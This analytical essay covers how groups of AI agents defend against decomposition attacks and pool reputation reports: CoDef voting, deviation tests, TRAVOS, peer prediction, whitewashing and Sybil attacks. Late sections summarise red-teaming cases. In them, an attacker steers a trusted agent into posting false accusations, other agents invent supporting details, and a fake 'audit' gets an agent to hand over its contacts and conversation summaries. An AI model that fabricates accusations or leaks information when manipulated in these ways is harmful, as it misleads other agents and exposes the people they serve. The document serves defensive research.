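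In CoDef's favor, it allowed more harmless tasks than self-voting on every model, by 12.8 points with Qwen3-32B and 8.7 with Gemini-2.5-pro. Knowing what the questioner has already received could plausibly produce this result, because a defender that knows the other pieces are still safe has less reason to refuse. A better experiment would keep the prompt the same and test the joined history and the use of several voters separately. It would compare CoDef with one defender voting alone with the joined history, and with several defenders voting with only their own histories.

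The best evidence that a longer history helps comes from a different setting, in which people spread a forbidden task over many innocent-looking questions to one AI service. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3-70B had a 0.71 chance of ranking a harmful case above a harmless one when it judged single questions, and a 0.86 chance when it judged each user's most suspicious past questions together. False alarms remained a problem, and the method assumes that each user keeps a stable account.

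### One vote or a majority

The study is inconsistent about how many votes it takes to block a question. The description of CoDef says that one is enough, but the account of the Honolulu scenario refers to majority voting. The difference matters. Take three defenders that each object to a dangerous question with probability 0.6 and to a harmless one with probability 0.05, and assume that their mistakes are independent:

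| Rule | Dangerous questions blocked | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One defender decides | 60% | 5% |
| Any of three can block | 94% | 14% |
| Two of three must agree | 65% | 0.7% |

These defenders have not shared any history. Letting any one of the three block raises the blocking rate from 60% to 94% only because there are more chances for one to object. Wrongful refusals also add up over a task. If a harmless task takes three questions, the defenders will refuse at least one of them 37% of the time under the one-vote rule and about 2% under the majority rule. In practice, defenders that run the same model will often make the same mistakes, so extra voters would help less and also do less harm.

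The one-vote rule also gives every member a veto. Patil and colleagues assume that all the defenders are honest, but a dishonest one could use the veto to stop a competitor from getting any answers. A majority rule prevents that, but a member could still leave a question out of the shared history.

The defenders in the experiment had other advantages that a real group might lack. Their instructions identified the sensitive combination and said that access to part of it was fine. A real group would have to list the sensitive combinations itself, and 20 kinds of data give 1,140 possible combinations of three. Once a group has that list and a joined history, ordinary software could do much of the defenders' job by refusing any question that would complete a listed combination. Patil and colleagues didn't test such a rule, which would be a useful comparison for CoDef.

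The attacker also waited for each answer before asking its next question, so the shared history could be updated before each new question. Members that synchronised their histories once an hour would miss an attack that took a minute. They also have to be careful about what they synchronise, because pooling the answers puts John's name, purchases and claims in one place, and the channels between agents can leak. In *AgentLeak* (2026), these channels had a leak rate of 57.8%, compared with 27.2% for the agents' final outputs. It would be safer to share only which kinds of data each questioner has received about which customers.

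### Later evidence

*PrivAct* (2026) reused the 119 scenarios to test a method of training models to protect private information. The defenders ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and the attacker again ran on Qwen3-32B. Untrained defenders using plain reasoning met the stricter measure of success in 42.4% of scenarios, and trained defenders did slightly better, at 44.3% to 46.3%. *PrivAct* did not test collaboration.

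Its starting figure for Llama-3.1-8B is more surprising than the improvement. It is about twice the success rate of plain reasoning in the original study, which was 21.7% of scenarios with the larger Qwen3-32B and 20.5% with Gemini-2.5-pro. Llama-3.1-8B seems unlikely to be twice as good at protecting secrets as either of them, so the score probably depends heavily on details of the set-up. This is another reason not to read much into differences of a point or two. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between CoDef and self-voting with the leading models of 2026.

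Protected information can also leak without anybody combining answers. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran 485 scenarios in which agents cooperated normally and nobody was attacking. An agent that was allowed to have a piece of information sometimes passed it to another that wasn't. The rate of disclosure to agents outside the original pair ranged from 0% to 52.2%, depending on how the researchers arranged the agents. In a further test, disclosure fell from 96.7% to about 29% when software checked whether each recipient was allowed to have the information. Nearly all the remaining leaks happened because the software didn't recognise the protected information.

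Leaks like these don't need a joint vote, because the recipient shouldn't have the leaked information even on its own. A group could therefore hold joint votes only for data that someone might try to assemble piece by piece, and otherwise use simpler checks on who may receive what.

### Blocking a question and judging the questioner

A defender can have good reason to refuse a question but no good reason to distrust whoever asked it. An insurance investigator might need John's name, purchases and claims to check a suspected fraud, and might have permission to see all three. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, by Glukhov, Han and colleagues, uses the term "dual-intent queries" in describing how safe-looking answers can help somebody infer something harmful. A defender can't be sure from the wording of such a question why somebody asked it.

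Wrongly judging a questioner untrustworthy can also do more harm than wrongly refusing to answer it. A questioner that is refused loses one answer and can explain itself and try again, but one judged untrustworthy could lose the business of every member.

A group that treated each refusal as proof of bad intent would mostly accuse honest questioners. Suppose 10 of 1,000 questioners are assembling sensitive facts, and the defenders refuse at least one question from 90% of those 10 and from 10% of the other 990. They would refuse 9 attackers and 99 honest questioners, so about 92% of those refused would be honest. The refusals might still be worthwhile if the data were sensitive enough.

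Patil and colleagues measured only whether the information leaked. The theory-of-mind prompt asks the defender whether the questioner has adversarial intent, but the researchers didn't score those answers. The CoDef prompt calls the questioner an adversary from the start, so the votes are poor evidence of whether defenders can recognise one.

To judge the questioner, members would first need to establish that one party received all the answers. The experiment assumes this, because every defender knows Alice by the same name. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same visible questions can come from one party that pools the answers or from several unrelated users, so defenders need reliable links between identities or other independent evidence to tell the two cases apart. This is even harder when agents change identity between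 questions.

Members would also need to know whether the questioner had permission to combine the data, and preferably what it did afterwards. A questioner that rewords a refused question and tries another defender looks much less trustworthy than one that accepts the refusal and shows its authorisation. Selling John's profile would be stronger evidence than either response to a refusal.

Until they have evidence of this kind, members should record each refusal only once, with the combination that the answer would have completed and "don't know yet" as the judgement. If the questioner received two answers and the group refused its third question, counting the refusal as one bad dealing would give an estimate of 0.60. If all three defenders that voted each recorded the same refusal, the estimate would fall to 0.43.

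To look for stronger evidence, defenders could invent a customer as a decoy and put the customer's name in one table, purchases in another and insurance history in the third. If somebody later sent that customer an advertisement for heart treatment, the defenders would know that a questioner had combined the tables. Giving each questioner a different invented customer would show which questioner was responsible, provided that it identified itself by the same name to all three defenders.

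## Finding false and mistaken reports from members

Suppose five members, A to E, have dealt with a seller that behaves well three times out of four. B, C and D report accurately to A, but E sends a false report.

| Member | Good dealings | Bad dealings | Estimate from these alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (its own experience) | 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| B | 15 | 5 | 0.73 |
| C | 7 | 3 | 0.67 |
| D | 8 | 2 | 0.75 |
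| E | 1 | 19 | 0.09 |

A's estimate is 0.53 with all 64 dealings included and would be 0.74 without E's. A can see that E's report doesn't fit the others but can't tell why from the numbers.

E may be slandering a competitor, or it may have confused this seller with another. An attacker may have stolen E's signing key. E may also be telling the truth about a seller that treats it badly. Members can also give false praise, perhaps to help a partner find customers. Several agents may divide the work, with some dealing honestly, like the "malicious spies" in the EigenTrust simulations. Salehi-Abari and White call these agents "enticers" in *DART*.

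A has to look beyond the counts to tell these explanations apart:

| Explanation | What A might find | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Slander | E's complaints are mostly about competitors, and it has no payment references | Stop counting E's reports |
| False praise | E praises agents that share its owner or buy from it | Stop counting E's reports |
| Collusion | Several members' reports change together, with no separate dealings behind them | Treat the group as one source at most |
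| Honest error | E's mistakes go both ways, and its records show how they arose | Correct the records and keep E |
| Compromised member | E's reports change abruptly after a long accurate spell | Suspend E's key and recheck its recent reports |
| Different treatment | E's payments and cancelled orders check out | Keep the report, and ask which members resemble E |

Honest raters can disagree widely. The researchers behind Cairn, the rating platform mentioned earlier, had one language model rate thousands of agents' comments and a second model rate 3,306 of them again. Chard reports a correlation of 0.85 between the two sets of ratings. The models agreed almost perfectly about very good and very bad comments, but on middling ones they differed by an average of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. If two members' ratings of a mediocre interaction differ by that much, the difference is poor evidence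 that either member is lying.

The main difficulty is that A can check a report only against what it already knows. If A had dealt with the seller 40 times, it could easily spot E's false report, but it would hardly need anyone's reports. If A had never dealt with the seller, it would have no experience to check E's report against, and that report alone would move its estimate from 0.50 to 0.09.

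### Testing a report against one's own estimate

Buchegger and Le Boudec (2004), in *A Robust Reputation System for P2P and Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*, propose a *deviation test*. They designed it for portable devices that pass on one another's messages without a central operator. Applied to A and E, it works as follows:

1. A subtracts the estimate in E's report from its own current estimate, ignoring the sign.
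2. If the difference reaches a fixed threshold, the report fails.
3. A accepts the report if it passes, or if A already considers E a trustworthy reporter.
4. A adds an accepted report to its own counts at a small weight, which was 0.1 in the researchers' simulations.
5. Whether or not A accepts the report, it raises its reporting trust in E after a pass and lowers it after a failure.

With a threshold of 0.3, the reports from B, C and D pass easily and E's fails by a wide margin. If A counts the three honest reports at a tenth of their weight, its estimate rises from 0.67 to 0.70. At full weight, the estimate rises to 0.74.

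The test works less well if A has no dealings of its own. A's estimate is then 0.5, so it rejects any report that gives an estimate of 0.2 or lower, or 0.8 or higher, whether true or false. It still rejects E's slander, but it would also reject an honest warning about a seller that cheated 19 times in 20. A would accept a milder lie of 5 good dealings and 15 bad ones, because the resulting estimate of 0.27 is as close to 0.5 as B's honest 0.73.

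A liar can also move A's estimate in steps. Suppose A counts reports at full weight and E first claims 7 good dealings and 11 bad ones. That report gives an estimate of 0.40, close enough to A's 0.67 to pass the test, and it lowers A's estimate to 0.46. E then claims 3 more good dealings and 15 bad, which also passes and lowers A's estimate to 0.33. A final claim of 18 bad dealings passes too and lowers it to 0.23. The limit of 20 dealings per reporter suggested earlier would have stopped E soon after its first report.

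Giving reports a small weight slows this down, but repeated reports can still add up. In Buchegger and Le Boudec's design, members periodically send their whole first-hand history, and the recipient adds it again each time. Apart from the fading of old evidence, ten copies of an unchanged history at a weight of 0.1 count as much as one copy at full weight. Numbering the records would keep the recipient from counting the same one twice.

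The exception for trustworthy reporters lets A learn surprising things from good reporters, but a liar can also exploit it by first agreeing with everyone. The researchers suggest several settings, one of which trusts a reporter that deviates in no more than 25% of cases. If B has agreed with A nine times and deviated once, its estimated rate of deviation is 2/12, or 17%, so A would accept B's next report even if it were outrageous.

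In Buchegger and Le Boudec's system, A reduces the influence of E's reports when they deviate, but doesn't punish E for them and judges E's conduct as a partner separately. The first member to discover that a subject misbehaves will contradict everyone else's reports. If the group punished that member, members would learn to keep such discoveries to themselves.

Mundinger and Le Boudec (2018), in *Analysis of a Reputation System for Mobile Ad-Hoc Networks with Liars*, studied the test mathematically. In their model, an honest agent sees the subject's real behaviour with probability p at each step, and otherwise hears from a liar that always gives the worst possible report. If lies get past the test, the honest agent's estimate on average settles at

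pθ / (p + (1 − p)ω)

where θ is the subject's true rate of good behaviour and ω is the weight of a report. But such extreme lies pass only while the agent's estimate is at or below the test's threshold. If the formula gives a value above the threshold, the estimate can't settle there, and it returns to the truth.

For the seller in the example, with a threshold of 0.3 and reports at full weight, lies can have a lasting effect only if they make up at least 60% of what the agent sees and hears. At a weight of 0.1, they must make up about 94%. Liars have no lasting effect until their number passes a certain level, and then they corrupt the estimate. Mundinger and Le Boudec call this sudden change a phase transition. These figures are reassuring about crude liars, but they don't cover E's gradual approach, because the model's liar never moderates its claims.

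### Comparing the members with one another

A could instead compare each member's report with the combined reports of the whole group. Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska proposed a filter that first pools everybody's dealings into one estimate of the seller's true rate. For each member, it then uses that member's dealings alone to calculate a range that probably contains the true rate. The ends of the range are *quantiles* of the member's Beta curve, such as the points with 1% of the probability below the lower end and 1% above the upper end. If the pooled estimate falls outside a member's range, the filter removes that member. It then recalculates the estimate and repeats the check until the estimate falls within every remaining member's range.

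The pooled estimate for the five members starts at 0.53. B's range is 0.49 to 0.91, which includes the estimate, so the filter keeps B, as it does A, C and D. E's range is 0.01 to 0.28, so the filter removes E. The new estimate is 0.74, which is within the ranges of all the remaining members, so the filter stops.

Now suppose that C and D join E, each claiming 1 good dealing and 19 bad ones. The pooled estimate is 0.26, which fits the three liars but not B, so the filter removes B. The estimate then drops to 0.11, below the 0.22 where A's range starts, so the filter removes A's own experience too. The final estimate is 0.06 for a seller that behaves well three times out of four. Pooling all the reports without a filter would have given 0.26, which is closer to the truth.

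A could at least exempt its own dealings from removal. That wouldn't help with short reports, which are common in thin markets. A report of two bad dealings and no good ones has a range that reaches up to 0.78, so the filter keeps it when the pooled estimate is 0.74. Many members could therefore each invent two bad dealings without having their reports removed. The filter would also remove an honest report from a small buyer that the seller had cheated in all ten dealings, since its range would end at 0.34.

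### Learning from a member's past reports

TRAVOS, an earlier model from Teacy and colleagues, rates a reporter by the outcomes that followed its past reports. Suppose A divides estimates into five bands, each 0.2 wide, so that E's report of 0.09 falls in the lowest band. A looks up the times it dealt with a seller after E had given an estimate in that band. If 7 of those dealings went well and 3 badly, E's low estimates have been far too pessimistic. The Beta model gives a probability of only about 0.0002 that the true success rate after such reports is between 0 and 0.2. TRAVOS uses this probability to measure E's accuracy, so E's report has almost no effect.

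B's estimate of 0.73 falls in the band from 0.6 to 0.8. If 15 of A's 20 dealings after similar reports from B went well, the probability for that band is 0.67. TRAVOS then moves the average and standard deviation of B's report towards those of a report with no information, leaving 67% of the original difference. B's 20 dealings then count as about six. B is discounted this heavily despite having been right all along because A's 20 outcomes can't establish B's accuracy very firmly.

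If C and D have the same reporting history as B, A's estimate is 0.69. If C and D instead join in E's slander and have never given such a low estimate before, A has no history for them in the lowest band. Their accuracy is then 0.2, simply the width of the band, and each report counts as about one dealing. The three methods give A these estimates:

| Method | Only E lies | C, D and E lie |
|---|---|---|
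| Add all reports | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Deviation test, accepted reports at full weight | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Quantile filter | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| TRAVOS | 0.69 | 0.62 |

The deviation test looks best here partly because the lies are extreme and A's own four dealings happen to be typical. TRAVOS limits the effect of the slander by giving little weight to unfamiliar claims, so it would give equally little weight to a true warning from C.

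It also has trouble gathering the evidence it needs. A can discover that E's low estimates are wrong only by dealing with the sellers E rates poorly. If A believes E and avoids them, A never sees an outcome that contradicts E's slander. And if those sellers behave erratically, A may blame E for their inconsistency.

TRAVOS would discard E's misleading reports, but BLADE, like HABIT, can interpret them by learning how likely a reporter is to give each rating to each kind of subject. As a simplified example, suppose every seller is either sound or unsound, and A thinks a new seller has a 0.67 probability of being sound. E has condemned 18 of the 20 sellers that A found sound and 2 of the 20 that A found unsound. After adding one imaginary case to each possible answer, A estimates that E condemns a sound seller with probability 19/22 and an unsound one with probability 3/22. If E condemns the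 new seller, A's probability that the seller is sound therefore rises from 0.67 to 0.93.

Such a consistent liar is as useful as an honest member. E could avoid this by answering at random, since its answers would then be equally likely for both kinds of seller. It could also exploit what A has learned by truthfully condemning an unsound seller, which would persuade A to trust that seller. A member that relies on BLADE therefore has to notice when a reporter changes its habits. In a thin market, the member may never meet 40 sellers that E has rated.

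Yu proposes a more flexible model, ACT, which adjusts its own settings by trial and error. It learns which witnesses to ask, how much weight to give each, and how far to rely on witnesses rather than direct experience. Yu reports that ACT was robust against colluding witnesses in simulations. ACT removes the need to choose these weights by hand, but it can adjust them only after the outcomes of dealings are known.

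### Screening witnesses in a language-model network

*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the deviation test to a network of language-model agents that work together on questions. In its system, RAPS, each agent has a "watchdog" that checks incoming messages for factual errors, misuse of tools and other faults. The agent also asks a few witnesses that have recently dealt with the sender for their first-hand ratings. It counts a rating if it already trusts the witness or if the rating passes a deviation test.

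This version of the test divides the difference between two estimates by their combined uncertainty. E's slander is 3.1 standard deviations from A's estimate with A's four dealings and 1.4 without them. With a threshold of 2, A would reject E's report in the first case and accept it in the second. An uncertain agent is therefore more likely to accept surprising warnings than under the fixed threshold, but it is also easier to deceive.

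The published formulas appear to contain an error. A failed test raises a witness's score, but a witness needs a high score to count as trusted, so anyone who implemented the rule literally would trust the witnesses that failed most often. The researchers presumably intended the reverse.

Li and colleagues tested RAPS on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. They instructed some agents to give misleading reasoning:

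| Honest agents | Attackers | Accuracy without reputation | Accuracy with reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 86.9% | 88.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 83.7% | 87.6% |
| 3 | 2 | 69.3% | 84.3% |
| 2 | 3 | 33.3% | 83.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 53.6% | 86.3% |

Accuracy held up even when three of the five agents were attackers, probably in large part because of the watchdogs. An agent that can check an answer for itself doesn't need an honest majority, and the watchdogs ran on the same capable model as the agents. The comparison removes the watchdogs and the witnesses together, so it doesn't show how much the witnesses contributed. The attackers' instructions also concerned their reasoning on the questions, so the results provide little evidence about witnesses that lie. Checking answers and dealing with lying witnesses are both harder in a market, because A's watchdog can't inspect a parcel that went to E.

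### Cairn and the loss of an honest majority

Cairn lets agents look up a tool, data source or other agent before using it and rate it afterwards. Its scoring rule is a version of the Beta model. The rater chooses a score s, from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless), and a weight w. The guidelines suggest a weight of 1 after using something and 0.5 after only inspecting it. The good and bad counts both start at 1, and each rating adds ws to the good count and w(1 − s) to the bad one. These additions halve every three days.

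Cairn calculates the average μ as usual, then pulls it towards 0.5 according to how much evidence there is:

- confidence c = n / (n + k)
- published score = cμ + (1 − c) × 0.5

Here n is the weight of the remaining evidence. The constant k is 3 on the live platform and 5 in the simulations below. If somebody gives a newly listed agent the worst possible rating, its average falls to 1/3, but confidence is only 1/4, so the published score is 0.458. An agent with no ratings has a score of 0.5 and a confidence of 0. The zero confidence distinguishes it from an agent with a long and mediocre record.

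These rules limit the effect of a single rating, but 20 worst-possible ratings would still lower a new agent's score to about 0.10. The formula gives those ratings the same effect whether they come from 20 raters or from one, and it has no term for reporting trust. Because of the short half-life, a rating from two months ago has about a millionth of its original weight, which suits tools that agents use all day better than sellers they meet twice a year.

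The researchers simulated six kinds of agent, which answered one another's requests and then rated one another:

| Behaviour | Answers | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Always correct | Truthful |
| Faulty | Correct with a fixed probability | Truthful |
| Persistent liar | Always wrong | Truthful |
| Slanderer | Always wrong | 0 for everyone |
| Colluder | Correct only for its allies | 1 for allies, 0 for others |
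| Camouflaged | Correct at first, then wrong | Truthful |

Only the slanderers and colluders gave false ratings. When raters were truthful, a faulty agent's final score differed from its true success rate by an average of 0.017. The system also caught 95% of the camouflaged agents within the simulated period.

Slanderers did little damage while they were a minority. When there were almost as many slanderers as honest raters, the system began to label nearly all honest agents as bad. Colluders had a similar effect once they were no longer a minority. The results Chard gives are averages over 100 runs.

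The change is abrupt because all honest agents in the same position fall below the threshold at the same time. Suppose 100 agents rate an honest one, and the system labels any agent with an average below 0.5 as bad. If the number of slanderers rises from 45 to 55, the honest agent's average falls from 0.55 to 0.45. That is a drop of only 0.1, but it changes the agent's label to bad.

The researchers also compared three ways of choosing which agent to call. They measured detection by F1, which combines the share of flagged agents that are liars with the share of liars that the system flags. A perfect F1 is 1.

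| Rule for choosing an agent | F1 for detecting liars |
|---|---|
| Choose at random | 1.00 |
| Choose in proportion to score | 0.94 |
| Choose only agents with a score of at least 0.5 and confidence of at least 0.2 | 0.07 |

The strict filter did badly because it stopped agents from calling suspects. With k at 5, one bad rating lowers a new agent's score to 0.47, and the filter excludes it. Other agents then gather no new evidence about it, and its score drifts back towards 0.5 as the rating ages. TRAVOS has the same problem when A avoids every seller that E rates badly.

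An F1 of 0.07 means that the group learned little about which suspects were guilty. An honest agent with one unlucky or malicious rating would have no easy way to clear itself of suspicion. The filter didn't necessarily leave agents worse off, though, since avoiding a suspect after one bad rating also avoids further bad answers.

Warnings were also harder to find than praise on the live platform. Given only a description of a task, Cairn's search put the right tool or data source in its top five results 65% of the time. The rate was 34% for tools and sources with mostly bad ratings and 72% for the rest. Complaints tend to describe failures in words that don't match the task, so a search that finds no complaints doesn't show that there are none. Looking up the subject by its identifier is safer.

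Anyone can read Cairn, and anyone with an access key can write to it. Its creators acknowledge that Sybil attacks remain a fundamental threat. An open platform has an honest majority only if attackers don't create enough identities to outnumber honest users, and the ERC-8004 ratings suggest that they often do. In a closed group of five, an attacker has to win over or take over three real members to gain a majority. If each member independently has a 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least three are compromised is about 0.9%, compared with the 41% given earlier for at least one.

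However, a majority of members is not necessarily a majority of witnesses. If only B and E have dealt with a seller, E supplies half the reports. A closed group should check how many members have records about a subject before it relies on any kind of majority. If there are only two witnesses and they disagree, the group should look at their evidence instead.

### Borrowing a trusted agent's standing

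An attacker can influence a group without joining it by persuading a member to speak for it. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each working for a person, posted in forums, sent messages and traded. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5-class versions, and had weeks of shared history. They voted on one another's posts, and agents with low scores lost access to some tools.

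In one test, an attacker called Alice manipulated an agent called Bob into posting a false claim that a third agent, Charlie, was behaving suspiciously. Alice nudged a few other agents to upvote and comment on the post. It drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from Bob. Some agents invented supporting details, such as that Charlie had been "probing for access permissions". An agent that called the discussion "a vibes-based witch hunt" received more downvotes than upvotes. Bob's owner had not approved the post, and nothing in the activity pointed to Alice.

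The attack worked because of Bob's good standing, and trusting members' reports based on their past accuracy would not have prevented it. A filter that compared Bob's reports with the majority's would soon have supported him, but 299 comments from 42 agents may contain no first-hand evidence. If the group had accepted only numbered records of dealings with Charlie, backed by messages Charlie had signed, it would have excluded most of the discussion. The invented details would at least have required forged evidence.

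Another test shows how an attacker can exploit a careful agent's habit of checking claims. Three agents under Alice's control wrote to a victim about a fictitious audit, each naming the other two as independent auditors who could confirm the story. Many agents complied. One received all three messages within eight seconds, then handed over the names of five agents it had been talking to and summaries of those conversations. Others refused, and one of them said that several agents agreeing didn't establish their authority. A member that wants a second opinion should therefore choose its own witness from a list that the agent making the claim can't influence.

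A Microsoft Research post recommends checking that apparent witnesses are independent, logging who told what to whom, and limiting how far and how fast messages spread. The suggestions come from case studies, and the post gives no figures for how well they work. Limiting the spread of messages would also slow genuine warnings. On the same platform, one agent's post about privacy became popular, and other agents later echoed it when they refused attacks that had previously succeeded.

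### Reasons to report, and to report truthfully

All these methods assume that members send reports. Writing a record takes effort, and most of the benefit goes to others. Economists call shared records a *public good* if one user's benefit doesn't reduce another's and nobody can exclude those who don't contribute. The usual result is free-riding, which Mundinger and Le Boudec describe among devices that save their batteries by not passing on other devices' messages. Members of a pool would be free-riding in the same way if they read every warning and wrote none.

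A closed group can exclude free-riders by giving access only to members that contribute. This gets members to write reports, but it doesn't make the reports true or useful. If the group required ten reports a month, a member with three interactions might invent the other seven.

Buchegger and Le Boudec point out that honesty can even be a disadvantage, because a truthful report helps the reporter's competitors. Praising others also makes the reporter look worse by comparison, while criticizing them makes it look better. They discuss a scheme by Jurca and Faltings in which agents buy reports from intermediaries, which pay a reporter only if the next report about the same subject agrees with it.

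Suppose half of all sellers are reliable and behave well 90% of the time, while the others behave well 30% of the time. After a member has a good dealing with a seller, the next customer's dealing will also be good with probability 0.75, and after a bad dealing, the next will also be bad with probability 0.625. In both cases, the member therefore does better by reporting honestly if the next member does too. This makes honest reporting a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no member can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

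Paying members when their reports agree fails when bad dealings are rare. If reliable sellers behave well 95% of the time and the others 70%, a member that has had a bad dealing should still expect the next one to be good with probability 0.74. The member would earn more by hiding the bad dealing, even though that is what others most need to hear about.

*Peer prediction* corrects this by paying each member according to how well its report predicts the next one. The operator works out what an honest report of "good" or "bad" implies about the next report, and pays more if this forecast gave a higher probability to what the next member reports. With these sellers, the forecast probability that the next dealing will be good is 0.74 after a "bad" report and 0.84 after a "good" one. If the payment is 1 minus the square of the probability forecast for the report the next member did not make, a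 member with a bad dealing can expect 0.806 for reporting it and 0.794 for hiding it.

Honesty is again an equilibrium, but its advantage over lying is only 0.012. A member that could gain more than that by harming a competitor would still lie, so the operator might have to make the payments very large. The operator also needs to know how common each type of seller is and how each type behaves, which is a lot to know about a new market.

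Honesty is also not the only equilibrium. If everyone always reports "good", each report helps to predict the next one, and each member earns 0.98, whereas honest members would average only 0.86. The reports would contain no information, but no member could earn more by being the only honest one. "Always bad" is an equilibrium too, although it earns them much less. Members could also collude to praise their partners and condemn everyone else. Buchegger and Le Boudec similarly object that the simpler scheme doesn't account for colluders that can influence the next report.

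A closed group can make these arrangements riskier by occasionally checking reports against something other than another report. It might use a decoy seller like the one described earlier, or ask for the bank reference behind one in twenty records, chosen at random. With the random checks, a member that invents ten records has about a 40% chance of being asked about at least one of them. Whether that deters lying depends on what the member would lose if caught. A member that expects to use the pool for years may care more about losing access than about any payment for a single report.

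## Subjects that hide or improve their record

A subject can mislead a group even when every member reports honestly. It can abandon a bad record and start again under a new name, spread its misconduct over several names, behave well until there is something worth stealing, or build a good record on easy work and use it to win harder work.

### Returning under a new name

A subject whose estimate has fallen below a stranger's can raise it by registering again under a new name, which is called *whitewashing*. For example, a seller that has had one good dealing and four bad ones with the members has an estimate of 2/7, or 0.29. Under a new name, its estimate rises to 0.50, the value the Beta model gives any subject without a history.

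The members could lower a stranger's starting estimate to 0.10 by splitting the two imaginary dealings into 0.2 good and 1.8 bad. The seller's old name would then have an estimate of 0.17, so the seller would do better to keep that name. But an honest newcomer would need seven good dealings in a row to reach 0.80, instead of three, and would have to find seven customers willing to deal with an agent that looks untrustworthy.

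*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows that some loss of this kind is unavoidable when traders can freely take new names. In its model, traders meet in random pairs. Each earns 1 if both are honest and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, it earns 2 and the other loses 1. After each round, some traders leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but nobody can tell a newcomer from an old trader with a new name.

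If names were permanent, the traders could deter cheating by punishing anyone who had cheated in the previous round. When traders can change names freely, a cheater can avoid the punishment by returning under a new one. The traders could instead threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any offence. This works in theory, but a single malicious trader or honest mistake would end all cooperation.

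In a sturdier arrangement, newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting that established traders will sometimes cheat them. Cheating an honest partner gains a trader 1 unit, so to deter it, starting again must lose the trader at least as much. If a tenth of the traders leave each round, established traders cheat newcomers about 58% of the time under Friedman and Resnick's formula. A newcomer then earns an average of about −0.05 in its first round, compared with 1 if everyone trusted it. Established traders gain part of what the newcomer loses, and the newcomer later recovers some of the loss by cheating other newcomers. The net loss is about half a unit per trader over a whole career, in which a trader would otherwise earn about 10.

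Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does much better if the population is large and traders occasionally make mistakes. Established traders must do enough better than newcomers that nobody wants to start over, and transferring money from newcomers to established traders creates that gap with the least waste. A group that tests new sellers with tiny orders therefore wastes more than one that places normal orders and asks for a discount. Online traders of *Magic* game cards had another version of the custom, in which the trader without a reputation sent their card first.

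A subject benefits from cheating and then changing its name only if it gains more by cheating than it loses as a newcomer. Suppose a seller gains 10 by cheating. If it changes its name and loses 8 during the newcomer period, it finishes 2 ahead. If it loses 12, it finishes 2 behind and does better to stay honest.

That assumes the members catch every offence. If they catch only half, a newcomer period of 12 costs the cheat an average of 6, and the members would have to raise the cost above 20 to deter it. Slow reporting causes a similar problem, because a seller that can cheat five members once each before they compare records gains 50 and needs only one new name. A group that shares records quickly can therefore treat newcomers better.

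Honest newcomers bear most of the loss. If 100 sellers join and five are returning cheats, the other 95 lose a total of 1,140 under a newcomer period of 12. The five cheats would together have gained only 50 from one offence each. The rule also deters sellers that would otherwise start cheating, so this comparison slightly understates its benefit, but the honest 95 do not recover their losses. Suspicion can also drive people away. Friedman and Resnick describe an online group for parents of premature babies that put some newcomers off when it began checking them after a girl had deceived its members.

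An entry fee makes new names expensive more directly, but the right fee differs between agents. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, poor traders value money a hundred times more than rich ones do. A fee has to exceed 100 to deter the rich from changing names, but a poor trader's whole career is worth about 10.

The preferred solution is a certificate that each person can obtain only once for each market. An intermediary checks who the applicant is, then certifies a new name without seeing it. The cryptographic method, a *blind signature*, works like signing the outside of an envelope lined with carbon paper, so that the signature reaches the letter inside. Traders can then welcome certified newcomers and distrust everyone else. If a name appears in the market just after the intermediary issues a certificate, the intermediary might still guess who is behind it.

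For AI agents, the intermediary would have to check the owner, since anyone can copy a program. Zhang and colleagues proposed tying an identity to both the responsible user and the agent's code, with a similar aim. An owner might still get round the limit by setting up another company.

Without such certificates, members have to look for signs that a seller has returned under a new identity. A new seller may appear just after an old one disappears and have the same bank account, photographs or software fingerprint. A shared bank account is strong evidence that the two are the same seller, but shared software is weak evidence because many honest sellers may run the same program.

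### Using several names at once

A subject can adopt a new name before its current one has a bad record. Suppose a seller that cheats in 30% of its dealings uses ten names and deals twice under each. About five of the names will have clean records and estimates of 0.75, and the seller can continue with only those.

Sybil identities can also rate one another highly, and Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that a large class of reputation rules can't resist this. Traupman describes these as rules in which scores don't change when agents swap names. Because the scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on who gave them, an attacker can copy a good agent's pattern with Sybil identities.

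Suppose an attacker who has done nothing for anyone registers three identities and has them rate one another exactly as agents A, B and C do in the EigenTrust example. If the rule has no founders and treats all six identities alike, each copy gets the same score as its original. With EigenTrust's fixed 20% of trust divided equally among the six, B and its copy both score 0.227.

If A is the only founder, the copies score zero, because trust starts with A and A has had no good dealings with them. The originals keep their earlier scores. This rule doesn't treat all identities alike, so the impossibility result doesn't apply. Cheng and Friedman also showed that some asymmetric rules like this resist Sybil identities, as Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) explain in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*.

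Zhang and colleagues simulated EigenTrust against a group of colluding agents in a network with only one kind of work. The attack success rate was 3.9% when EigenTrust started from agents known to be honest and 23.0% when it started from everyone equally. Choosing agents at random did better than the equal start, at 14.1%. The colluders did not create extra identities, so the figures measure resistance to mutual praise, not to Sybil identities.

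A closed group of defenders counts only its members' reports, so by design it starts from known agents. An attacker must treat a member well before it can gain anything.

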